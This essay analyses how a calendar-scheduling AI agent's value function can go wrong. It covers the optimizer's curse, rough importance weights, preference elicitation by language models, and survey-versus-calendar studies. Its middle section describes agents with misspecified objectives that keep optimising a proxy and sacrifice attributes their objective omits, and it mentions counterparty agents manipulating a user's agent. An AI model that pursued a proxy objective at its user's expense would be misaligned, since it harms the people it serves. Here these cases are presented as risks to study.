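Even if the agent's scores are right on average, the score of the slot it books tends to be too high. A slot can score highest because it is good or because the agent overrates it, so picking the highest score favors overrated slots. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Optimizer’s curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest case, in which three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 above the true value. For three equally good meeting slots and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent would overrate its choice by 0.085 on average.

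The optimizer's curse weakens as the differences between the options' values grow, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced that paper's figures after an error was found in the simulation.

| Separation between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
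|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of one, the original paper had given an expected disappointment of only 0.22.

When three slots are equally good, expected disappointment is at its highest, but regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. The harm then comes from how the agent uses the inflated score, which may lead it to accept a meeting that the user would decline if she knew how little she would like the slot, or to skip a question it should have asked.

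An agent that picks the option it rates highest tends to overrate its choice more when it has more options. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, and the highest of thirty averages 2.04. If an agent with σ = 0.1 searches two weeks and finds thirty equally good slots, it will overrate its choice by about 0.20 on average. Regret can also rise. If the best slot has a single rival worth 0.10 less, the agent picks the best slot 76% of the time. With nine such rivals, each worth 0.10 less, it does so only about 34% of the time, and the expected loss rises from 0.024 to 0.066.

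The standard remedy is to pull each score towards what is typical for slots in general, and to pull harder where the evidence is weak. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper uses a hierarchical Bayesian analysis to do this, as does an article on decision trees that the post's author published a year later. In the simplest version, true values across slots have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the corrected score is

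μ + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (u(t) − μ).

If σ is the same for every slot, the correction moves all the scores toward μ by the same proportion and keeps their order, so the agent books the same slot but estimates its value more realistically. If σ differs between slots, the order can change. Suppose μ = 0.50 and τ = 0.20. A 15:00 slot that the user has booked for years scores 0.75 with σ = 0.05, and its corrected score is about 0.74. An 8:00 slot that she has hardly ever used scores 0.80 with σ = 0.30, and its corrected score is about 0.59. Without the correction, the agent would book the 8:00 slot because it has so little evidence about that time.

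### The case that rough values are good enough

Small errors do little harm on average, so a designer might reasonably stop worrying about the exact numbers. In psychology, Dawes (1979) made a similar argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* about formulas that predict an outcome by adding up several weighted measures. He calls such a formula proper if it uses the statistically best weights and improper if the weights come from anywhere else, such as intuition. He and his colleague Corrigan compared people's judgments with several kinds of formula, including some with random weights. For these, they fixed only the sign of each weight in advance, drew its size at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set.

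The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome in three of the studies. The last column gives regression weights tested on data not used to estimate them.

| Prediction | People's judgment | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of 90 students from 10 measures, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
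| Later faculty ratings of 111 students from 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the estimated ones in both student samples and lost clearly in the large sample of patients. Dawes suggests that estimated weights start to do better at 15 or 20 observations for each measure. For a calendar agent that scores slots on hour, travel and the gap since the last meeting, that would mean 45 to 60 informative bookings. The earlier example had only 24 among its 80 meetings. The comparison is rough, and an agent might need more bookings, because a booking shows only which slot was chosen, while a grade is a number. Dana and Dawes later ran larger comparisons of the same kind in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (2004). They drew small samples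 from large sets of real and synthetic data and tested the weights on the full sets.

Correlation is an indirect measure for an agent that books a single slot, because a formula can order most slots well and still miss the best one. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, looked at the top choice itself. Their method was to generate random decision problems with known "true" weights, give a simple rule only the ranking of those weights, and measure the rule's hit rate and the average value it lost by missing the best option. All three of the ranking formulas they tested did surprisingly well, and one called the rank-order centroid did best. It averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With n features, the one ranked i-th gets the weight

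w(i) = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

If a user says only that the hour matters most, then travel, then the gap between meetings, the agent can calculate the weights of these three features as 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, repeated the exercise with 5,000 random problems for each combination of 5 to 15 features and 5 to 50 options. Centroid weights had an average hit rate of 81%, and the option they scored highest was one of the two best in at least 90% of cases. The hit rate fell moderately as the number of options grew. These figures assume the agent knows exactly how each option performs on each feature. When it knew only how the options ranked on each feature, the hit rate dropped to between 70% and 78%.

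Suppose the user's true weights are 0.50 for the hour, 0.30 for travel and 0.20 for the gap. One slot scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 on these features, for a true value of 0.58. Another scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for a true value of 0.67. With centroid weights, the agent scores the slots 0.68 and 0.65 and books the first, for a regret of 0.09. Regret here couldn't exceed about 0.22 for any set of slots, because the weights are off by a total of 0.22 and each feature runs from 0 to 1.

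How well the shortcuts do also depends on what a simulation assumes about people. Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, drew the true weights in two ways. In the joint draw, every set of weights that adds up to 100% was equally likely. In the separate draw, they picked each weight independently and then rescaled the set, which tends to make the weights more even. The hit rates were:

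| Features and options | Joint draw, centroid | Joint draw, equal | Separate draw, centroid | Separate draw, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90% | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| 6 and 12 | 81% | 50% | 76% | 61% |
| 12 and 12 | 83% | 46% | 73% | 59% |

Equal weights look much worse here than they did in Dawes's studies, partly because finding the best of twelve options is a stricter test than ordering them roughly. The centroid weights also lose ten points in the largest problem when the true weights are more even, and a flatter formula then reaches 87%. Nobody knows which distribution of true weights is closer to that of people who use calendar agents, so the advantage of any one formula is less certain than the advantage of having a ranking at all.

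These simulations also assume that the user ranks the features correctly. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* drops that assumption by adding random error to people's judgments of the weights. Under some levels of error, asking how many times more important one feature is than another led to better decisions than asking for a ranking, so more detailed answers can be useful even when they are noisy.

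Dawes's result holds only if the formula contains the right features and its designer knows the direction in which each one counts. Earliness would be a bad feature for the invented user, because she likes 10:00 and 15:00 better than 9:00 or 13:00, and no single weight on earliness could fit that pattern. Dawes also warns that the result may fail when the features are negatively correlated. If X and Y are standardised features with correlation r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is 0.80 when r = 0, but 0.50 when r = −0.5 and zero when r = −0.8. Meeting slots may often have negatively correlated features. If the hours the user likes best tend to require the longest trips, the best slot depends on the weights, and the agent shouldn't guess them.

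### The case that small errors can be costly

The average error of a value function is a poor guide to its errors at the slots an agent will choose. If the mean absolute error over n available slots is m, the absolute errors add up to nm, so regret can be as high as nm. Suppose an agent searches 100 slots and its scores are right to within 0.01 for 99 of them. The hundredth, 6:00 on a Saturday, is worth 0.05 to the user, but the agent scores it at 1.00. The mean error is only about 0.02, but if the best slot is worth 0.90, the agent chooses the Saturday slot and the regret is 0.85. A test on past bookings would probably not reveal the problem, because nobody has booked that slot.

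*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a slight error in the agent's objective ruins a whole sequence of decisions. The agent should pass through an intermediate state, which has no worth of its own, to reach a goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything again. If the objective gives even a small reward to the intermediate state, the agent never reaches the goal, because it can average M/20 by staying where it is, which is more than it would average by going on.

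A calendar agent could make the same mistake if it inferred values from how often the user does something. Suppose a client meeting is worth 1.00, each one is followed by thirty working days with no meetings worth booking, and preparation sessions have no value beyond leading to the client meeting. The user's calendar is full of preparation, so the agent gives each daily session a value of 0.05. With these values, preparing every day scores 0.05 a day, while holding the client meeting scores only about 0.03 a day when averaged over that day and the thirty after it. The agent therefore keeps postponing the client meeting and schedules more preparation. The 0.05 error would hardly matter if the agent chose between the two only once, but it adds up because the agent can schedule preparation every day.

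A value function can also leave out something the user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility depends on several attributes of the world, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing forever. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its objective. If this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

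A person can lose the omitted attributes and still be no worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation must end badly, whatever incomplete objective the robot has, exactly when two conditions hold. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to create these conditions. The first trade between two attributes may be worthwhile, but later trades add less value and take more away.

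The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome sets all four to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement pushes each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, which gives a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

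Suppose an agent may move a user's existing meetings to hours she likes better, but its value function omits unbroken time for concentrated work. Each move gains her 0.10 from the better hour. The first move also loses her 0.03 in concentration, the second 0.06, the third 0.09 and so on, because each one breaks up a longer stretch of free time. She is better off by 0.12 after three moves but worse off by 0.03 after six, when the agent calculates a gain of 0.60. The theorem allows unlimited losses if the omitted attribute can fall without limit. A working week has a fixed number of hours, so the loss in a calendar is bounded, but early gains could still be followed by losses.

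*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine wrong objectives by training agents in four simulated environments, and classed them as errors of weight, definition or scope. In a calendar, an error of weight would be giving too much weight to the hour of a meeting and too little to travel. An error of definition would be measuring time for concentrated work by total free hours, even if they come in half-hour pieces. An error of scope would be protecting the user's time only during the working day. With some objectives, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as they became more capable. A value function that works well with a weak scheduling agent may therefore fail with a stronger one, although the experiments did not involve calendars or language models.

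### Search, rearrangement and the other side

These two bodies of work disagree less than they seem to, because they study different decisions. In the simulations of approximate weights, the options are fixed, the list of features is complete, and nobody chooses the options to exploit the agent's mistakes. An agent that picks one of four ordinary free slots for a meeting with a colleague faces a similar situation. If it scores the right features, ranking them by importance will usually be good enough, and its designers would gain more from finding a missing feature than from refining the weights.

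A wide search, such as one across several weeks, gives the agent more chances to find a slot that it badly overrates, and takes it to hours for which it has little evidence. A shorter list of candidates and the correction for uncertain scores each limit both problems.

Rearranging the calendar is riskier still, because the agent then creates its own options and can keep sacrificing whatever its value function omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant and values the others correctly, any change that scores higher on its value function also benefits the user. An agent can't deliberately hold constant an attribute it has no information about, but leaving existing meetings in place is a crude substitute, since it preserves most of what the user has already arranged.

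Their other remedy is for the user to update the objective often, so that it always covers what currently matters most to her. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and makes small changes between updates. That is a reason to have a calendar agent move one or two meetings and then check with the user, rather than reorganise her month.

A counterparty who benefits from the agent's errors can cause the worst loss every time. In the five-slot example, suppose exactly two slots are open for each meeting. If all ten pairs are equally likely and the agent breaks ties at random, average regret is about 0.06 with the stated values and 0.075 with the inferred ones. If the counterparty chooses which two slots to offer, it can raise regret to 0.35 with the stated values by always offering 9:00 and 15:00, and to 0.30 with the inferred values by always offering 10:00 and 13:00.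 It doesn't need to see the agent's scores, because it can learn from a few meetings that the agent favors 9:00. It can exploit only errors that repeat, because it can't plan around errors that change every time.

Colleagues who want a convenient hour for everyone have no reason to look for errors in an agent's value function. But in the Microsoft Research benchmark, the requesting agent's values are the exact inverse of the user's, so it gains whatever the user loses. Some requesters also try to manipulate the user's agent, and three of the four models tested got substantially worse outcomes against these requesters. The user's agents had the correct value function, so the result doesn't measure how much more a counterparty could gain from wrong scores.

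## Experiments on asking people what they prefer

The calculations so far take the errors in a value function as given. When the function is based on what a user says, its errors depend on how the agent asks and how well she already knew her own preferences.

### Four ways to ask about a meeting

| Procedure | Scheduling question | Work for the user | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | "From 0 to 100, how good is 10:00 on Tuesday?" | One judgment per slot | An order, and sizes if the numbers are reliable |
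| Swing weighting | "Your meeting is at 17:00, an hour away, with no break before it. Which would you fix first, and how much would the other fixes be worth by comparison?" | One judgment per feature, but a hard one | How much of one feature is worth giving up for another |
| Comparing example schedules | "10:00 with a 40-minute trip, or 15:00 by video?" | Easy choices, but many of them | An order, and limits on the trade-offs |
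| Stating rules | "Is there anything I should never book?" | A sentence or two | Hard constraints and exceptions, rarely sizes |

Scoring every slot directly soon becomes tedious, since two working weeks of eight-hour days contain 160 half-hour slots. Polls such as Doodle and When2meet ask only whether each time is possible. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, point out that such a poll can't record that someone would take a morning meeting only if no other time suited everyone. Brzozowski, Carattini and colleagues (2006), in *groupTime*, instead had people express their availability as preferences, and used machine learning to predict their answers so that they had less to fill in. Because a person in a group can gain by calling 9:00 impossible when it is merely unpleasant, they aimed to put social pressure on users to tell the truth while leaving them some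 plausible deniability. *Togedule* (2025) keeps the poll but uses GPT-4 to adjust which times each person sees.

Swing weighting is named after the swing between a feature's worst and best levels. Suppose the user gives 100 points to fixing the hour, 50 to removing the trip and 30 to adding a break. Dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. Using these weights still means assuming that the features' effects add up. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, who built the calendar assistant PTIME, used a model that also allows for interactions between pairs of features. With seven features, someone has to supply weights for 21 pairs as well as the seven single weights.

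Comparisons let the user state a preference without giving numbers. If she picks a 10:00 meeting with a 40-minute trip over a 15:00 video call, she values the earlier hour more than avoiding 40 minutes of travel, and asking again with 60 minutes narrows the range. But each answer gives little information. Five slots have 120 possible orders, and six two-way answers can distinguish only 64 of them, so a full ranking can take at least seven questions. Ten slots can take at least 22. The groupTime system showed people sample schedules, which also lets them judge a whole day rather than an isolated hour.

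### From a sentence to a constraint

Rules in ordinary language are the easiest to give, and a language model can now turn them into a form a program can use. To collect such rules, Lawless and colleagues first had 64 employees of a large technology company keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled for a week. The employees typed each request as if to a chat assistant, entered the details in a commercial calendar tool, and then wrote down up to five preferences in response to the times it suggested. The diaries covered 114 meetings and contained 211 preferences.

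The time of day or the day of the week accounted for 54% of the preferences. Others concerned breaks between meetings, rooms, or which attendees had to be there. Some were really facts that affect a slot's value, such as when a parent had to collect a child. The participants also described information missing from their calendars, including a colleague's real working hours and whether a block on someone's calendar was a meeting or just time set aside for work. An agent that infers values from calendar history would not have this information. Of the opening requests, 57% left out the meeting's length and 28% left out the period in which it should take place.

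Lawless and colleagues then built a prototype, MeetMate. The user enters the attendees and the length in a form and types everything else as chat. A language model first checks whether the system has the information a request needs. If it does, the model writes a short Python function f(t) that returns 1 if slot t satisfies the request and 0 if it doesn't. The program then picks the slot with the highest total

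w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t).

The user never supplies the weights w. The language model keeps the constraints in order of priority, partly by judging how strongly the user worded each one, and the system sets the weights so that each constraint outweighs all the lower ones combined. For three constraints, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would do this.

This is a stated value function that ranks priorities without measuring how much each one matters. For the invented user, "I like mornings, and nothing late, please" would become two constraints. If "nothing late" has a weight of 2 and "mornings" a weight of 1, then 9:00 and 10:00 both score 3, 13:00 and 15:00 both score 2, and 17:00 scores 0. The scores for 9:00 and 10:00 are equal even though their true values differ by 0.50. MeetMate can also suggest several slots, and it spreads them out because some people in the diary study found adjacent suggestions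 useless. It starts with the earliest high-scoring slot and adds the ones that make the set most varied. If it suggested three slots to this user, they would be 9:00, 13:00 and 15:00, and her favourite would be left out.

To measure how accurately the models wrote the constraints, Lawless and colleagues applied the diary preferences to an invented company of 32 employees and had software developers write a correct version of each function. The results in the table are from tests in which a model first shortened each request.

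| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the system could handle the request | 81.8% | 79.8% |
| Code that ran | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Accepted times that met the preference | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Suitable times that the code accepted | 92.6% | 94.0% |

When GPT-4 worked from the original wording, its code accepted only 89.6% of the suitable times. The last two rows leave out code that failed to run. They probably average many perfect functions with a few useless ones, since a single reversed inequality sign gets nearly every slot wrong. They also compare the code with a developer's reading of the sentence, which may not be what the speaker meant. Newer models should make fewer programming mistakes, but better programming won't help them determine when a particular user's afternoon begins.

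### Preferences that appear only with a proposal

Ten people from the diary study then spent an hour each with MeetMate, scheduling meetings for an imaginary company and thinking aloud. The study is useful mainly as a record of how people discover what they want. It cannot show how often the prototype finds a good time, because most of the tasks were deliberately hard and Lawless and colleagues report no success rates.

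One participant said throughout the interview that they always wanted the first time when every required attendee was free. Near the end, they rejected such a time because it was late in the day and they had started work at seven. Another asked for a 15-minute break after two hours of back-to-back meetings. When the researchers asked about their usual practice, this participant dropped the rule for days when nothing followed the meetings or when they would only be listening in one of them. An agent that had collected both rules in advance would have treated them as firm.

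Seven of the ten participants preferred to receive several suggestions at once, and one of them explained that even imperfect options help to find a compromise. This supports showing proposals early, but the study had no comparison group that listed its preferences first, so it gives no estimate of how many preferences emerge only when people see proposals. It also doesn't distinguish preferences that users had forgotten from ones they formed on the spot. This distinction hardly matters for the meeting at hand, but it matters if the agent saves the preference for next month, because a forgotten preference will probably still apply, while a new one may depend on the options the user happened to see.

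Chat also had drawbacks. One participant rewrote the same preference four times, and several wanted a form for fixed matters such as working hours. Lawless and colleagues counted 14 errors by GPT-3, the language model used in these sessions. Six were faulty code, and two came from differences over what a word meant, such as whether the afternoon starts at noon (the system) or 13:00 (the user). Participants could not see the code. When a reversed inequality sign in the code for a 24-hour limit led to an odd suggestion, one participant made up a plausible reason for it. A user who does that will not correct the mistake.

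### Letting a language model ask the questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced interviews led by the model, whereas MeetMate mostly waits for the user to object. GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes in one of three ways: inventing cases for the person to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. For a calendar, an invented case might be "A client can only do 8:30 on Friday. Should I accept?"

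The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. After the interview, each person answered new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those answers from the transcript. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by p(correct), the probability the model gave the person's actual answer. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Unlike a hit rate, this measure distinguishes a confident prediction from a lucky guess. They also tracked the gain in accuracy over each minute of the interview, to reward methods that learn quickly.

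The interviews did better than a paragraph written by the participant in six of ten comparisons on the gain in p(correct), and in seven of ten on the measure that takes speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three subjects, though the difference for moral judgments was not statistically significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. With only 19 to 31 people for each method and subject, the study supports a modest advantage for interviews but is too small to rank the question styles.

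Longer interviews with newer models do not always help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had DeepSeek models interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked them 25 questions about dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their answers with an accuracy of 0.400 from the full transcripts and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 0.407. For the 26 people who also answered a fixed set of follow-up questions, the model's own follow-ups did no better, at 0.402 against 0.394.

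To find the cause, Su and colleagues had another model examine the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found no evidence in them that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. The interviews did contain information about personality, since using them raised the accuracy of predicting each person's self-reported personality type from 0.326 to 0.543. But the questions covered ten broad areas of psychology, whereas GPT-4 in the earlier study was given the kind of decision to predict. For a calendar agent, this suggests asking about Friday's 8:30 call rather than about the user's attitude to work.

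Other recent work focuses on choosing better questions. In one restaurant example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a model that began with general questions learned that the user avoided spicy food sooner than a model that began by asking about particular dishes. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by how much information they are expected to yield, and it improved film recommendations for 200 simulated profiles. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training raised a score for overlap with reference questions from 0.4 to 0.68. This is weak evidence about decisions, because a question can closely resemble a good one without helping the agent choose a calendar slot. Simulated users also answer from a fixed profile, which makes them much easier to interview than real people.

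### Why sincere answers can mislead

People may form a preference in response to the question, as the Las Vegas gamblers in Slovic's review seem to have done. According to Lawless and colleagues, research on how people construct preferences also finds that they come to value the features of an option they chose more, and those of an option they rejected less. If a user picks 10:00 despite a long trip, she may therefore give travel less weight in her next answer, and the agent will partly be measuring the effect of its own first question. Li and colleagues tested for such an influence by comparing the later answers of people interviewed by a model with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. That is reassuring about short interviews, but they compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

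Importance weights can go wrong even if the user's tastes are stable. Suppose a user says that time of day matters twice as much as travel, and she is thinking of trips of up to an hour. This week, the slot at her best time requires a 15-minute trip. Another slot requires only a 10-minute trip, but its time of day is worth 0.75 on a scale from 0 for her worst time to 1 for her best. On the travel scale she had in mind, the first slot scores 0.92 overall and the second 0.78. If the agent rescales travel so that 10 minutes counts as 1 and 15 minutes as 0, but keeps the two-to-one weights, the first slot scores 0.67 and the second 0.83. The agent then gives up the better time to save five minutes of travel, with a regret of 0.14 on her original scale.

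For that narrow range of trips, the correct weights would be 24 to 1. Decision analysts call it range neglect when people fail to adjust weights to the range of the options. A swing question names both ends of the range to prevent this, but it works only if the user thinks about those ends and doesn't just repeat that the hour is twice as important.

A user can also leave things out without noticing. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well their written paragraph covered what mattered. After participants saw the test cases, the average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for online articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral judgments. Before seeing the cases, they would have told an agent that their instructions were fairly complete.

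Ellis and Huang found a similar difficulty even though people could see their own 13 lottery choices as they wrote their instructions. An agent with no information about the person matched 65% of later choices. Written instructions added six percentage points to this, and past choices added nine. An agent given two well-chosen past choices did as well as one given the instructions. When Claude Opus 4.5 described each person's choices in words, an agent using the description matched 73%, so words could convey most of the information in the choices. Descriptions by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own instructions. People were also poor judges of which source served them better. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people delegated to the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

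Finally, people can say yes to an imagined meeting without having to attend it. Economists call the gap between such answers and real choices hypothetical bias. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The paragraphs participants wrote in that task made predictions slightly worse than no information did. But most of this research cannot measure hypothetical bias properly, because the later answers are hypothetical too. Nobody in Li and colleagues' study had to read the articles, and Su and colleagues compared interviews with answers about imagined dilemmas. Ellis and Huang did pay people according to both their choices and their instructions, so careless hypothetical answers probably don't explain the three-point gap between the two agents. A user who tells her agent that 8:00 calls are fine has no such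 incentive to answer accurately, and a record of when she actually works would be a better check than another question.

### What a statement can add

Ellis and Huang tested their agents on lotteries built to resemble those people had already seen, which suits an agent that relies on past choices. A calendar user's circumstances change more. If she has to collect a child from school at 15:30 from next Monday, an agent that relies on her old bookings will keep scheduling meetings at 15:00 until she has refused enough of them. She can prevent even the first bad booking by telling the agent about the change in one sentence. A remark such as "I'd rather meet at 10:00, but nobody offers it" can also distinguish two users with identical calendars, and an agent can use invented cases to ask about situations that neither user has faced.

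Users can also state an aim they have not managed to act on. If someone who regrets accepting late meetings says "stop me taking calls after five", she is asking the agent to depart from her past behaviour. Some users will abandon such a rule the first time their manager wants a late call. The agent can ask about that case when the user states the rule, and again when she has a real invitation to refuse.

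## Surveys matched with real calendars

*Rhythm of Work* (Sun, Mok and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison between what people say about their meeting hours and when they actually meet. The study took place at a large multinational technology company. It began with eight interviews of about 45 minutes, in which employees went through a typical week on their own calendars and described how they would rearrange it if they had full control. The researchers used the interviews to develop a survey, which 165 eligible employees answered, and 101 of them let the researchers link their answers to their calendar records. The researchers also analysed 6.9 million meetings among 211,000 employees in October 2022, but had survey answers from very few of them.

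Interviewees warned that their calendars did not accurately show how they spent their time, because they skipped many of the listed meetings. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only meetings that a person had joined online. This excludes invitations that people ignored, but also meetings they attended only in person.

### What people said they wanted

For each hour from 7:00 to 21:00, respondents marked whether they typically worked, whether they would like to work, and whether they would like to have meetings. Only 3.5% of the preferred meeting hours fell before 8:00 or after 18:00, compared with 13.5% of the typical working hours. An agent that treats every working hour as suitable for meetings would therefore book many unwelcome ones.

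Overall, 80.1% of respondents found some times of day more suitable for meetings than others, and 19.9% had no strong preference within their working hours. Sun and colleagues also sorted the answers and the written reasons into types.

| Subject | Preference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | All meetings in the morning | 20.6% |
| | All meetings in the afternoon | 12.1% |
| | All meetings in the middle of the day | 15.8% |
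| | Any time except the start or end of the day | 35.8% |
| | Any time within working hours | 19.9% |
| Gaps between meetings | As few gaps as possible | 25.5% |
| | Blocks of meetings with breaks between them | 10.3% |
| | Gaps for rest | 27.8% |
| | Gaps for tasks and preparation | 35.2% |

The time-of-day shares add up to 104%, which the paper does not explain, so they are best read as approximate.

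Some people gave the same reason for opposite preferences. One respondent wanted mornings free of meetings because they did their best thinking then, while another wanted morning meetings because they were more alert. An agent told only that its user is "a morning person" could easily book meetings in the wrong half of the day. Preferences also varied with people's circumstances. Commuters were more likely to want the start and end of the day free, people with hands-on work tended to prefer morning meetings, and people with scientific work tended to prefer afternoon ones.

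Respondents disagreed most about how to space their meetings. When asked to place three new meetings in a week, 50% put them on different days and 40% put them all on one day. People with more meetings were more likely to want them back to back. This preference may come from their workload, since someone with six hours of meetings may ask for no gaps only to keep one usable stretch of time free. If so, they might answer differently in a quieter month.

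### What their calendars showed

Sun and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents with linked calendars into three groups, based on whether they preferred to meet in the morning, at midday or in the afternoon. They then plotted when each group actually met. The times of all the meetings people attended did not clearly reflect these preferences. But among meetings people had organised themselves, the morning group's peaked before noon and the afternoon group's peaked after it. The midday group's meetings were spread more evenly and fell later than the group had said it wanted. Lunch may explain part of that shift, because respondents generally avoided meeting at noon.

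The paper presents this evidence as curves on a graph, with no measure of agreement such as the share of organised meetings that fell within each person's preferred hours. Comparing groups can also hide differences between individuals. If 60% of the morning group organised their meetings in the morning and the rest organised theirs at all hours, the group's peak would still come before noon.

In the records of all 211,000 employees, people who averaged less than an hour of meetings a day had most of their meetings around noon, while those who averaged five or more hours had meetings spread much more evenly across the day. Sun and colleagues suggest that busy people fill the better hours first and then have to use the others. Employees in time zones ahead of Coordinated Universal Time tended to meet later in their local day. Meeting times also differed greatly by job, and programme managers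 and legal staff had unusually many meetings at the start and end of the day.

Some habits did match what people said. Mondays had 87% of the average daily meeting load and Fridays only 63%, and five of the eight interviewees wanted a light Monday or Friday. But only 5.5% of survey respondents were in the group that wanted to avoid meetings on those days, so quiet Fridays may reflect company custom more than personal preference.

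To study gaps, Sun and colleagues divided the time from 8:00 to 18:00 into five-minute blocks and counted every free stretch of at least ten minutes as a break. The average number of breaks rose to about two at four hours of meetings a day, then fell. They infer that people lose much of their choice over breaks once meetings fill about half of an eight-hour day.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. One meeting in the middle of an empty day leaves two free stretches, three separate meetings can leave four, and a completely full day leaves none. The number of free stretches would therefore rise and then fall as the day fills, even if people placed their meetings at random. Differences between jobs are more informative because they remain when meeting hours are equal. With the same number of meeting hours, human resources and sales staff had more breaks than designers, engineers and scientists.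 The human resources and sales staff may have wanted more breaks, or they may have had shorter meetings.

### Why attended meetings did not match

The best-supported explanation for the mismatch is that people cannot always meet at the hours they want. If so, their meetings should spread into other hours as their calendars fill, and the workload analysis found this pattern. Working with distant colleagues should also push meetings to awkward times, and 94% of respondents had recently worked across time zones. However, the workload analysis covers people whose preferences are mostly unknown, so it shows that busy people meet at more varied hours, but not that each of them would rather meet at noon.

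Power would explain why the meetings people organise fit their preferences better than those they only attend. One respondent wrote, "The biggest problem is that I don't control my calendar", and explained that customers schedule more than half of their day. Outside office work, LISER, a socio-economic research institute in Luxembourg, reports that less educated workers, immigrants and minorities more often work at times they like less. But the meetings people organise may also differ in kind from those they attend. A chat between two people is easier to place at 10:00 than a review with twelve, whoever organises it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare meetings of similar size and purpose organised by people of different rank.

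Misreporting is a weaker explanation, because if people had badly misdescribed their favourite hours, the meetings they organised should not have matched their answers either. But the survey asked people to look at their calendars as they answered, so misreporting could still have produced a match. Someone who saw that she usually arranged meetings at 10:00 may have reported that habit as a preference.

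A change in preferences should also have weakened the match for organised meetings. Given the group curves, a large shift shared by everyone is unlikely, but individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The study can't detect such changes because it has only one survey and one month of records.

### Which bookings an agent should trust

These results support giving more weight to organised meetings than to accepted ones. The difference has to be large, because there are usually many accepted meetings. Suppose a user attends 100 meetings for which both 10:00 and 15:00 were free. She organised 20 of them and put 14 at 10:00. Her colleagues proposed the other 80, and 24 of those were at 10:00.

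| Weight on each accepted meeting | Estimated share for 10:00 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0 | 70% |

Even at a quarter of the weight, the accepted meetings completely hide her preference for 10:00. Ignoring them leaves only 20 bookings, and the 95% interval is then about 47% to 86%. No study has measured the best weight, which must depend on how freely the user can decline or move an invitation. Until an agent has seen more of the meetings she organises, asking her is probably better than adjusting the weight.

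Sun and colleagues also warn that busy people's calendars may be unreliable evidence of their preferences. Suppose a user controls ten hourly slots a day and always fills the ones she likes best. With one meeting a day, her calendar shows her favourite hour. With five, it shows which five hours she prefers but not their order, and with nine it shows only the hour she likes least. An agent that counts bookings would give the nine booked hours the same score.

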